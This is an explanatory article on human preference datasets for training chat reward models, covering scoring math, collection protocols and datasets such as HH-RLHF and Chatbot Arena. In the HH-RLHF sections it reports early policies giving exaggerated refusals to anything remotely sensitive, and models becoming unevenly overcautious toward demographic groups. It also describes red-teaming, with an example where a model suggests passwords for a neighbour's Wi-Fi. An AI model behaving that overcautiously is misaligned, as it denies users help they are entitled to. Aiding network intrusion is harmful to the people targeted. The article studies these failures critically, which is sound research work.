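# Human preference datasets for chat models: how collection protocols, turn counts and response length differ and why it matters for reward models

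## What a preference dataset records and how a reward model uses it

A human preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Each entry holds a prompt, two or more answers to it, and a person's judgement of which answer is better. Developers use these datasets mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a chat model to give answers that people like. They first use the judgements to train a reward model, a separate neural network that gives any answer a single score. They then use the scores to train the chat model, which the literature calls the policy.

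Developers train reward models on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Collecting the judgements is expensive, and companies keep most of them private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. Much research outside these companies therefore depends on a few public datasets. These datasets differ in who judged the answers, at what point in a conversation they judged them, how many turns the conversation had and how long the answers were. Any of these differences could change what a reward model learns.

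### One conversation and its record

Take an invented conversation. A user asks a chatbot why the leaves of a basil plant are turning yellow, then how often to water it. Next the user mentions that the pot has no drainage hole and asks what to do, and finally the user wants a weekly care schedule. At each of these four points the chatbot produces two candidate replies, the user picks the better one, and the conversation continues from the pick. The third judgement might leave this entry in the dataset:

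| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | The user's three messages so far and the two replies already picked |
| Response A | Advice to move the basil to a pot with a hole (60 tokens) |
| Response B | Advice to put gravel under the soil, with general tips on light and feeding (140 tokens) |
| Label | A preferred |
| Strength (optional) | A slightly better |
| Written reason (optional) | Gravel will not keep the roots out of standing water |

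A preference pair, or comparison, consists of a context, two responses and a label. The context is the latest user message and all earlier messages, which the reward model receives before the response. It excludes replies the user rejected in earlier turns, because the conversation continued without them. Some datasets also let the judge declare a tie.

A preference label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and that all the answers shown may be wrong.

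Response length is the size of one answer, and any reported length should include its unit. "Move the basil into a pot with a drainage hole." has ten words and 47 characters. It has about a dozen tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes, but the exact number depends on the model.

### Three turn counts for one conversation

An exchange consists of two messages, one from the user and the reply to it. Papers often call an exchange a turn, but some count every message as a turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the AI company Anthropic's first public preference data, uses both terms in neighbouring plots, one counting "conversational turns" and the other "exchanges".

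If the dataset keeps all four judgements on the basil plant, it stores four pairs. Assume 20 tokens for each user message:

| Pair | Messages in context | Context length (tokens) | Chosen response (tokens) | Rejected response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 180 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 220 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | 290 | 60 | 140 |
| 4 | 7 | 370 | 110 | 110 |

The number of turns reported for this conversation depends on how they are counted. It has four turns if a turn is an exchange and eight if a turn is a message. Averaging over the stored pairs gives 2.5, because the pairs end at the first, second, third and fourth exchange. All three counts are correct, and published turn counts for real datasets differ in this way. If the user had judged only the final reply, the dataset would hold only the last row, and the average over pairs would be four exchanges.

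Splitting one conversation into several pairs is called unrolling. Each chosen reply is added to the context for the next exchange, so context length can grow even when response length does not, as in this example.

### From labels to scores

Almost every reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y in a context x a score r(x, y). The chance that a judge prefers A to B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

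P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one to the other. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the odds that a labeller would prefer A are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. The probability is σ(0.8), or 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 of 100 labellers would prefer A.

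Training minimises a loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The user preferred A, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37 with natural logarithms. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69, and a score for B 0.8 higher than A's would have given 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, with a gradient proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the chosen response, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the last. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences".

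The predicted probabilities can be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by score difference and compared the share their reward models ordered correctly with the share the formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very closely. Models also trained on comparisons about harmful replies ordered slightly more pairs correctly than predicted.

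Adding 10 to both scores, which makes them 11.2 and 10.4, leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy without a separate reward model, states the general result in a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by some function of the prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the zero point is a convention. OpenAI's researchers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

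A reward model learns about length from the length gap, which is the length of one response in a pair minus the length of the other. Suppose the network adds 0.01 to the score for every token. In the basil pair, response B then gains 0.8 over A from length alone, although the label prefers A, so training lowers the 0.01. The effect would be just as strong if the responses had 560 and 640 tokens. If both had 600 tokens, the length terms would cancel and the pair would have no effect on the 0.01. A dataset of long answers in pairs of similar length can therefore carry less information about length than a dataset of short answers with wide gaps.

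Average length still counts for something. Real networks do not respond to length in a straight line, and their scores are less trustworthy at lengths that never occurred in training. (Later experiments found that length drives reward-model scores to a surprising degree.)

Any part of the reward that depends only on the context cancels in the same way, since both responses share that context. A long conversation therefore affects the loss only by changing how the two responses compare. The gravel advice is bad because the user has said that the pot has no hole. Without that message, the two responses would be much closer in quality.

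The Bradley-Terry model fits preference data less closely than its formula suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the model was made for contests among many players, whereas each chatbot answer is compared with very few others. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but an answer in a preference dataset may appear only once, so its score depends mostly on how well the reward model generalises from other texts.

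### From scores to a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

RLHF proper changes the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average of

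r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a copy of the policy frozen before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy drifts from that copy. With β at 0.05, an answer that has become about 22,000 times more likely (a log ratio of 10) loses 0.5 points, so a gain of 0.8 in score shrinks to 0.3. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

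*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward network. It replaces r(x, y) in the pairwise loss with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The full expression for the reward has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

### The choices in a collection protocol

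The rules that produce a dataset make up its collection protocol. Six choices recur:

- who writes the prompts: paid workers, volunteers or users with real problems;
- which models write the responses;
- who judges, and whether the judge also wrote the prompt;
- whether the judge ranks responses against each other or rates each one separately;
- whether the scale allows a tie;
- whether a judgement falls at every exchange or only at the last.

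In Bai and colleagues' dataset, crowdworkers wrote the messages and chose between the replies at every exchange. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they may have misread what a customer wanted. People who judge replies to their own prompts know what they meant, but may also reward flattery. Lambert leaves open which arrangement is better, but notes that a conversation has to continue in real time, so collecting several exchanges is hardly practical unless the person writing the messages also judges the replies.

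A rating is a score for one response, say 4 out of 5. A ranking orders responses to the same prompt. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the textbook's accompanying course that nearly everyone trains on rankings of two responses and keeps ratings as extra information. Ratings can be converted into pairs. The developers of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, did this by pairing the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. This loses information, because a pair rated 5 and 4 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes preferences as less noisy and easier to combine across judges, but absolute scores as more informative.

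The two forms can also contradict each other. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored each response from 1 to 7 while looking at both members of the pair. The resulting order was inconsistent with the order from separately collected ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because scores can tie, the rate expected by chance is not exactly 50%, but the disagreement is still large. The researchers attribute it to people attending to different qualities when they see two answers side by side.

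Ranking more responses at once gives more pairs for the same reading effort. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all pairs from the same prompt together.

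Scales for comparing two responses differ in how many points they have and whether they allow a tie. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. But the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so they used preference strength only to filter the data.

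Plain Bradley-Terry has no place for a tie. Even two identical responses get a 50% chance of winning each. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, revive an extension that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a judge reports a preference only when the difference passes a threshold:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − α)

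The tie gets the probability left over after both possible wins. For equal responses to tie half the time, α must be log 3, or about 1.1. The basil pair, with its difference of 0.8, then splits into 43% for A, 13% for B and 44% for a tie. In translation and summarisation experiments, Chen and colleagues found that near-equal pairs made ordinary DPO worse when each was labelled with a forced winner, and that the extended version could train on them as ties without that loss. Most developers discard such pairs instead. Human-labelled ties are also scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists their absence as a limitation of its own experiments and attributes it to cost.

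In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy when the current version of the policy produced it. Lambert uses the term more loosely for preference data, to describe responses from the model in training or its close relatives. Public datasets are usually off-policy for whoever downloads them, because the responses came from somebody else's models.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote the responses. For example, if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the policy writes all three equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If the policy mostly writes B, nearly all pairs of different responses compare B with A or C. The best fit then scores A well above C and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although judges prefer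 C 70% of the time.

Experiments support the same conclusion, but less directly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, reports PPO runs with 17 reward models. The policy performed about equally well with decent reward models from its own lineage, whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. It performed significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model or trained on a different distribution of prompts. Lambert cites this as support for on-policy data, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the responses' source. *CroCo* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B, and keeping everything else fixed. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and were often flat or slightly lower, whereas training on EuroLLM's own answers had won in 10 of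 14 settings. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

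## 2020 to 2022: single answers, then conversations compared at every turn

The early open preference datasets compared two responses to a single post or question. OpenAI released comparisons of summaries in 2020 and of answers to questions in 2021, and other groups inferred preferences from votes on web forums. In 2022 Anthropic released comparisons from whole conversations, with a judgement at every exchange.

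### OpenAI's summary comparisons

Reddit users often add a short summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), to a long post. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such posts to train a summarisation model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They kept 123,169 posts after filtering. One filter kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to minimise the effect of length on judgements of quality.

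The summaries in the pairs came from a changing mix of sources, including the original human summaries, supervised models and several policies that the team trained during the project. The team had no systematic plan for the mix and sampled from whichever policies seemed most useful at the time.

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers did not. They hired through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, put everyone through paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For each comparison, labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they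 were that one summary was better than the other. For each labeller, 10 to 20% of the questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss disagreements in a chat room or on video calls.

The release contains 64,832 comparisons. On the subset that the researchers had labelled most, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole reward-model training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Random choices would give 50% agreement. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed comparisons with each other, so much of their disagreement was probably not a fixed difference in taste.

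Two of their findings about noisy labels are relevant to later datasets. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model.

Length still affected the results despite the length filter. The policies learned to write longer summaries than the human ones, and controlling for length reduced how often people preferred the policies' summaries by about 5%. People still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

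### WebGPT's answers with references

For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to search the web through a text-only browser, quote passages from the pages it found and write an answer citing them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers and released the 19,578 it had marked as suitable for reward modelling.

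A comparison took about ten minutes. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its support and its relevance.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on separate qualities, such as coherence and unsupported information.
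7. Compare their overall usefulness.

The contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without checking facts independently. For most of the project, the researchers required every step in only 10% of tasks and just the last rating in the rest. They trained the reward model on that last rating alone. The rating scale had five points, including a tie, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". Training the model to predict some of the other annotations as well did not significantly improve its accuracy.

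Nakano and colleagues kept ties and gave each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one. With d for the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when the two answers have equal scores. It rises to 0.77 when the scores differ by 0.8 in either direction, so training on a tie pulls them together. If the team had discarded ties, the reward model would have had no direct evidence that some differences between answers do not matter to people.

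WebGPT pairs also differ from ordinary preference pairs in that the two answers share only the question, and each has its own quotes. The reward model takes the question, quotes and answer together as input. The effect of the quotes on the score therefore does not cancel in the loss, and the model can learn to score an answer higher for its sources as well as its text.

The judges were 56 contractors, mostly with a university degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The agreement rates for the summaries were almost the same but were calculated differently. When one judge chose a tie and the other had a preference, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either judge was indifferent.

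### Votes in place of a judge

Paid comparisons are slow to collect. Forums already hold millions of answers with votes, but votes depend on visibility as well as quality. An answer posted early has more time to receive votes.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset that Stanford researchers documented in early 2023, uses the time of posting to deal with this. Suppose two people comment on the same Reddit post. If the earlier comment has the higher score, readers may have liked it better or may simply have seen it more. If the later comment has the higher score, it won despite having had less exposure. SHP therefore includes a pair only in the second case and labels the later comment as preferred. (One line of the dataset's documentation gives the order the wrong way round. Its introduction and data fields make clear that the preferred comment is the later one.)

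*SHP-2*, a larger successor with 4.8 million pairs, applies the same rule to Reddit and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In one example, a user of the academia site asked what to tell an author who wants to know whether you reviewed their paper. One answer scored 2 and another, posted more than six hours later, scored 5, so the dataset includes the pair with the later answer marked as preferred. It would have excluded the pair if the scores had been reversed.

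The original SHP has about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2. It excludes edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. It also includes at most 50 comments per post, because a few popular posts would otherwise have supplied a large share of the pairs.

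The timing rule corrects for exposure, but not for voters influencing each other. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts more votes. The Stanford researchers warn that the resulting preferences may differ from what independent voters would have chosen. Because the preferred comment under this rule is the later one, a reward model could also pick up any trait that late comments tend to share, whether or not readers value it.

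The ratio of the two vote scores is a rough measure of preference strength. In a Stanford test on the cooking forum, a model trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and on no more than five pairs per post, predicted close pairs more accurately than a model trained on everything. This does not necessarily contradict Stiennon and colleagues' finding that weak labels were worth keeping, because the Stanford test changed both the ratio threshold and the number of pairs per post, and a narrow gap in votes is not the same kind of evidence as a trained labeller's hesitation.

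Anthropic had already used StackExchange votes in 2021, without a timing rule. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave every answer the score

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. The researchers sampled two answers with different scores from each question, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional point requires roughly twice as many votes. Answers with 9 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair. An accepted answer with three upvotes also scores 3, as does an unaccepted one with seven. The formula does not distinguish votes gained by answering early from votes gained by answering well.

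Askell and colleagues trained their reward models first on these pairs, then on a smaller set of human comparisons. Training on the preference loss alone transferred badly to other tasks, and the team suspected that the models had learned trivial features such as text length and word frequency. Adding a second objective, predicting the text of the better answer, greatly improved transfer. The team did not directly test whether length was a cause, but later researchers ran length experiments on both StackExchange and WebGPT data.

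The public versions of the StackExchange data use simpler rules. *StackExchange Paired*, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, matches a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one and takes at most ten pairs per question. Hugging Face's engineers trained a reward model on 100,000 StackExchange pairs for their tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL*. People wrote the answers in both SHP and the StackExchange sets, so a reward model trained on them learns from human writing but then has to score machine-written text.

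### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic's dataset, usually called HH-RLHF for "helpful and harmless", is the first in this sequence that records conversations with a chatbot. Bai and colleagues collected it in two halves through nearly identical interfaces. A comparison went as follows:

1. A crowdworker writes a message. In the helpfulness half it asks for advice or help with a task. In the harmlessness half the worker is red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a harmful reply.
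2. The interface shows two responses, either from one model or from two different ones.
3. The worker picks the more helpful and honest response, or, when red-teaming, the more harmful one.
4. The picked response becomes part of the conversation, and the worker writes the next message.

A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Average turn and token counts for this and the other early datasets appeared in 2023, in tables comparing the datasets side by side.

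The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they told them that lying is not helpful. They did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

In red-teaming conversations, the worker picks the more harmful response. A reward model should learn to score that response lower, so training treats the other one as preferred. Because the conversation continues from the response the worker picked, the context at later turns contains preferred responses in the helpfulness half of the data and dispreferred ones in the harmlessness half.

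Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, unlike the two OpenAI teams. Stiennon and colleagues had found low-confidence labels useful, and Nakano and colleagues had kept ties.

### The workers and their agreement with researchers

Bai and colleagues started with workers in the United States who held a "master" qualification on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, MTurk. Roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers focused on these workers and judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They assumed that people who wrote well and led interesting discussions would also judge replies better, and writing was easier to spot-check than labels. The workers who passed stayed on for the rest of the project. The team later added workers from Upwork after a similarly light check, but about 80% of the datasets still came from MTurk.

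Bai and colleagues measured their agreement with the crowdworkers only afterwards. It averaged about 63%, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's projects. That is 13 points above chance, compared with 23 points for Stiennon and colleagues' training set. The test used about 320 pairs from a dataset from which the weakest preferences had already been removed, so near-ties can explain only part of the gap. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models were also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

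The selection method may not be the cause of this difference, because the protocols differed in other ways too. OpenAI's labellers had detailed instructions and a narrow task, whereas Anthropic's workers had an open-ended task and used their own definitions. The figure does show that a single HH-RLHF label is weak evidence of what a researcher would have chosen, though many labels together are better evidence. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many labels averaged out individual errors.

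### Three sources of responses

The dataset has three parts, which differ in the models that wrote the responses. Most of these models had 52 billion parameters.

| Part | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | A context-distilled language model |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting among its samples |
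| Online | 22,000 | None | A succession of policies trained with RLHF |

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a long prompt preceded every conversation. Here the prompt contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The context-distilled model was the only one available at the start of the project. Rejection sampling is Bai and colleagues' name for best-of-N sampling. They usually used 16 samples and a reward model trained on the base data. For the online part, the team retrained its reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks and used the new policies to collect more comparisons.

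The responses improved from one part to the next, which made the comparisons harder. A reward model trained on all three parts picked the preferred response in 74% of base pairs, 70% of rejection-sampling pairs and 67% of online pairs. A reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF therefore depends on which part the test pairs come from.

The harder pairs were also more useful. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only base comparisons and the other drawing evenly from all three parts of the data, and then used each to train a policy. Both runs used only helpfulness data and the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data, and since the two datasets were the same size, quantity does not explain the gain. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of where the responses came from, because the two policies were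 also trained on different prompts and the researchers believed that their crowdworkers had probably improved over the course of the project.

### Accuracy by exchange

Because HH-RLHF contains a judgement at every exchange, Bai and colleagues could check whether their reward models became less accurate later in a conversation. On a large held-out test set, accuracy was somewhat higher on the first exchange and nearly constant after that.

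This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use conversation data, because the reward models did not become steadily worse at ranking replies as the context grew. The result does not explain why they did worse after the first exchange. Later pairs might be noisier, closer in quality or harder for a model to read. They are also a selected group, since a conversation reaches its fifth exchange only if the worker chose to continue it. The test measured how well models handled later exchanges, not how much those exchanges contributed to training.

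### When the harmful reply steers the conversation

Because the worker's pick continued the conversation, helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on, and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Anthropic wanted the red-teaming conversations to get worse for its research on harmful behaviour, because this allowed workers to push a model as far as it would go. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this also made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

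Suppose a worker asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network. One reply refuses and the other suggests some common passwords to try. The worker picks the second, and training will treat the refusal as preferred. But the conversation continues from the reply with the passwords, so both candidates at the next turn come from an assistant that has already started to help. The better one may be better only because it gives less detail. The dataset never shows how a good assistant would respond to the worker's second and third attempts after refusing the first.

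As a result, a model trained on the harmlessness data learns what to avoid without seeing what an excellent reply looks like. Bai and colleagues had in mind a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. A flat refusal is much easier to learn and already scores very well against the replies in the data. Early policies learned something like it, giving the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

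The reward scores fit this account. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores were in the upper tail of the scores for the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were well within the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too far for harmlessness and not far enough for helpfulness.

The two goals also conflict in the reward model. A model trained mainly on one half of the data did much worse than chance on the other, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. Models trained on both halves could learn both goals, and larger ones were less affected by uneven proportions, so the difficulty lay mainly in training the policy on the scores.

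As a partial fix, Bai and colleagues used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. For future datasets, they recommended that workers mostly pick the response that moves the conversation in the more beneficial direction, even while red-teaming. In early trials, however, workers were sometimes confused when they had to provoke a harmful reply and then choose the least harmful one, and they made mistakes. The team thought clearer instructions would be necessary.

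The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting the same red-teaming data under both rules. Refusals might have been the easiest thing to learn under either rule.

### How researchers regard HH-RLHF now

HH-RLHF became a standard dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 other papers had cited the dataset more than 1,000 times and developers had used it to train over 200 models. People still use it in small experiments on newer models. For instance, *Olmo HH Helpful* (xiaoqingsun004) describes training a version of the open model Olmo 3 on the base helpfulness data with DPO.

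Its reputation as safety data has suffered. Chehbouni and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of about 4,200 preferred responses from the harmlessness half. Only 11.8% were refusals or helpful explanations of why the request was a problem, which is what one would want from a harmless assistant. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but workers had found the alternative worse. Bai and colleagues had claimed only that the preferred response was the less harmful of the two, so these are not labelling errors. The steering rule probably contributed to the harmful responses, because it led conversations to points where both replies were bad.

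The audit also found prompts that were hardly red-teaming, such as a question about what you would write with alphabet soup. The dataset gives these the same weight as prompts about violent crime. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half than in the helpfulness half. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained small, older models on the data, the models became overcautious to different degrees about different demographic groups.

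*Elephant in the Room* (2024) presents a version of the dataset cleaned of pairs that were empty, repetitive, toxic or too close to call. The cleaning removed about 5% of the training pairs, mostly because they were too close to call, even though Anthropic had already dropped the weakest preferences. It removed 44% of pairs from the base harmlessness test set, nearly all for toxicity, which is consistent with the hand count in the audit.

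The dataset remains important partly because companies have published little since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the documentation of six families of language models, including Anthropic's Claude. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis had to rely on Bai and colleagues' paper and one other from 2022, the only documentation available. Chalkidis found that companies disclose less in more recent work about how they collect human feedback, although they still aim for much the same helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

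## From 2023: volunteers' conversation trees and anonymous model battles

OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to compare chatbot answers. In 2023, two open projects turned to the public instead. OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to write and rank conversations under shared guidelines. Chatbot Arena let anyone use leading models for free in exchange for judging which of two gave the better answer.

### OpenAssistant's trees

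Volunteers wrote nearly everything in the OpenAssistant dataset, including the assistant's replies. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 people contributed through a website. It divided the work into small tasks, so that little was lost when someone left halfway:

1. A volunteer writes a first prompt. A lottery picks the prompts to develop, and several people check each one for spam and quality.
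2. Volunteers playing the assistant write competing replies.
3. Others label each reply for spam, rule violations and quality.
4. Others rank the replies to the same message.
5. A volunteer playing the user answers one of the replies, and the process repeats from there.

The messages form a tree with the first prompt at its root, and any path from the root is a valid conversation. Unlike an Anthropic conversation, which continued only from the reply the worker picked, a tree can continue from any competing reply, so some contexts contain replies that the rankers liked less. Like OpenAI's labellers, the people who ranked replies usually had not written the prompt.

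The settings that Kilcher and colleagues published required three rankings for each set of replies. The team merged the rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. The method counts how many people prefer each reply to each other reply. It then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

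Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third because it conflicts with them, so the merged order is A, B, C. A reward model trained on this order is trained to score A above C, although four of the seven people preferred C. Such cycles require an unusual split of opinion. A more common problem is that the merged order doesn't show whether the rankers were unanimous or divided.

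The release has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 69,614 assistant replies. The messages belong to 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of these contain only a first prompt still waiting in the lottery, so they have no replies to compare. Only 10,968 trees are complete. These have 92,365 messages, or about 8.4 each, spread over several branches. The average across all trees is 2.4 messages, mostly because so many contain only a prompt. A comparison table from 2024 nevertheless lists all 66,497 trees as conversations.

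Kilcher and colleagues do not report the average number of exchanges or the average response length. Their published settings, which changed during collection, allowed two replies per message and a maximum depth of five, which limited each path to three exchanges.

The guidelines told rankers to penalise replies that buried the requested information under "superfluous details", and not to rank replies by how long or short they were. But the team also added a progress bar to the page where volunteers wrote replies, to encourage longer messages. Whether rankers followed these instructions has to be checked in the data.

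The volunteers were a narrow group. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The team recruited respondents through its Discord chat server, which probably over-represented the most active members, but a few very active people supplied a large share of the messages.

OpenAssistant's reward models, like those trained on SHP, learned from human-written replies. RLHF improved the project's models on some benchmarks but not on others, whereas OpenAI had reported large and uniform gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that using human-written replies explained at least part of the difference, and they planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers to test this.

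### A battle in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to rank chat models. (The platform was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena.) A user types any message, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, hiding the models' names until after the vote. The user can vote for one answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or send both models another message before deciding. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that users cast about 30,000 votes in the first month, without registering or being paid.

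This design keeps conversations short. In the original Arena, voting ended the comparison because the models were no longer anonymous. A user who saw a clear winner in the first pair of answers had little reason to write again before voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns across 243,329 conversations. A turn here must mean an exchange, because even one exchange contains two messages. At least about two thirds of the conversations must therefore have stopped after the first exchange. Those that continued are not a random sample, since many probably did so because neither of the first answers was clearly better.

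When a user does continue the conversation, each model replies based on its own earlier answers. The two final responses then have different contexts, and the vote may reflect the whole conversation. The effect of the context therefore no longer cancels in the loss, and the reward model can also learn from differences in the earlier answers.

The site gives no grading rules. Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to set a consistent rubric for so many people, and chose pairwise votes because they are easier for users than scores. Identical votes can therefore have quite different reasons behind them. Suppose two users each ask for a function that sorts a list of dates. One runs both answers and votes for the code that works, while the other reads only the explanations and votes for the friendlier one. The dataset records both votes in the same form, so reward model training has no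 basis for treating the first as better evidence of correctness. Letting people ask about whatever they are curious about and judge the answers by what they wanted also gives the Arena its variety.

Unlike an ordinary comparison, a vote for "both are bad" indicates something about absolute quality. To fit a Bradley-Terry model, developers have to drop these votes or treat them as ties, which loses the information that the user found both responses bad.

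LMSYS also paired models of similar strength more often, because those battles were more useful for ranking them. This is efficient for a leaderboard, but it means more of the votes compare answers of similar quality, and those votes are likely to be noisier.

### The public releases

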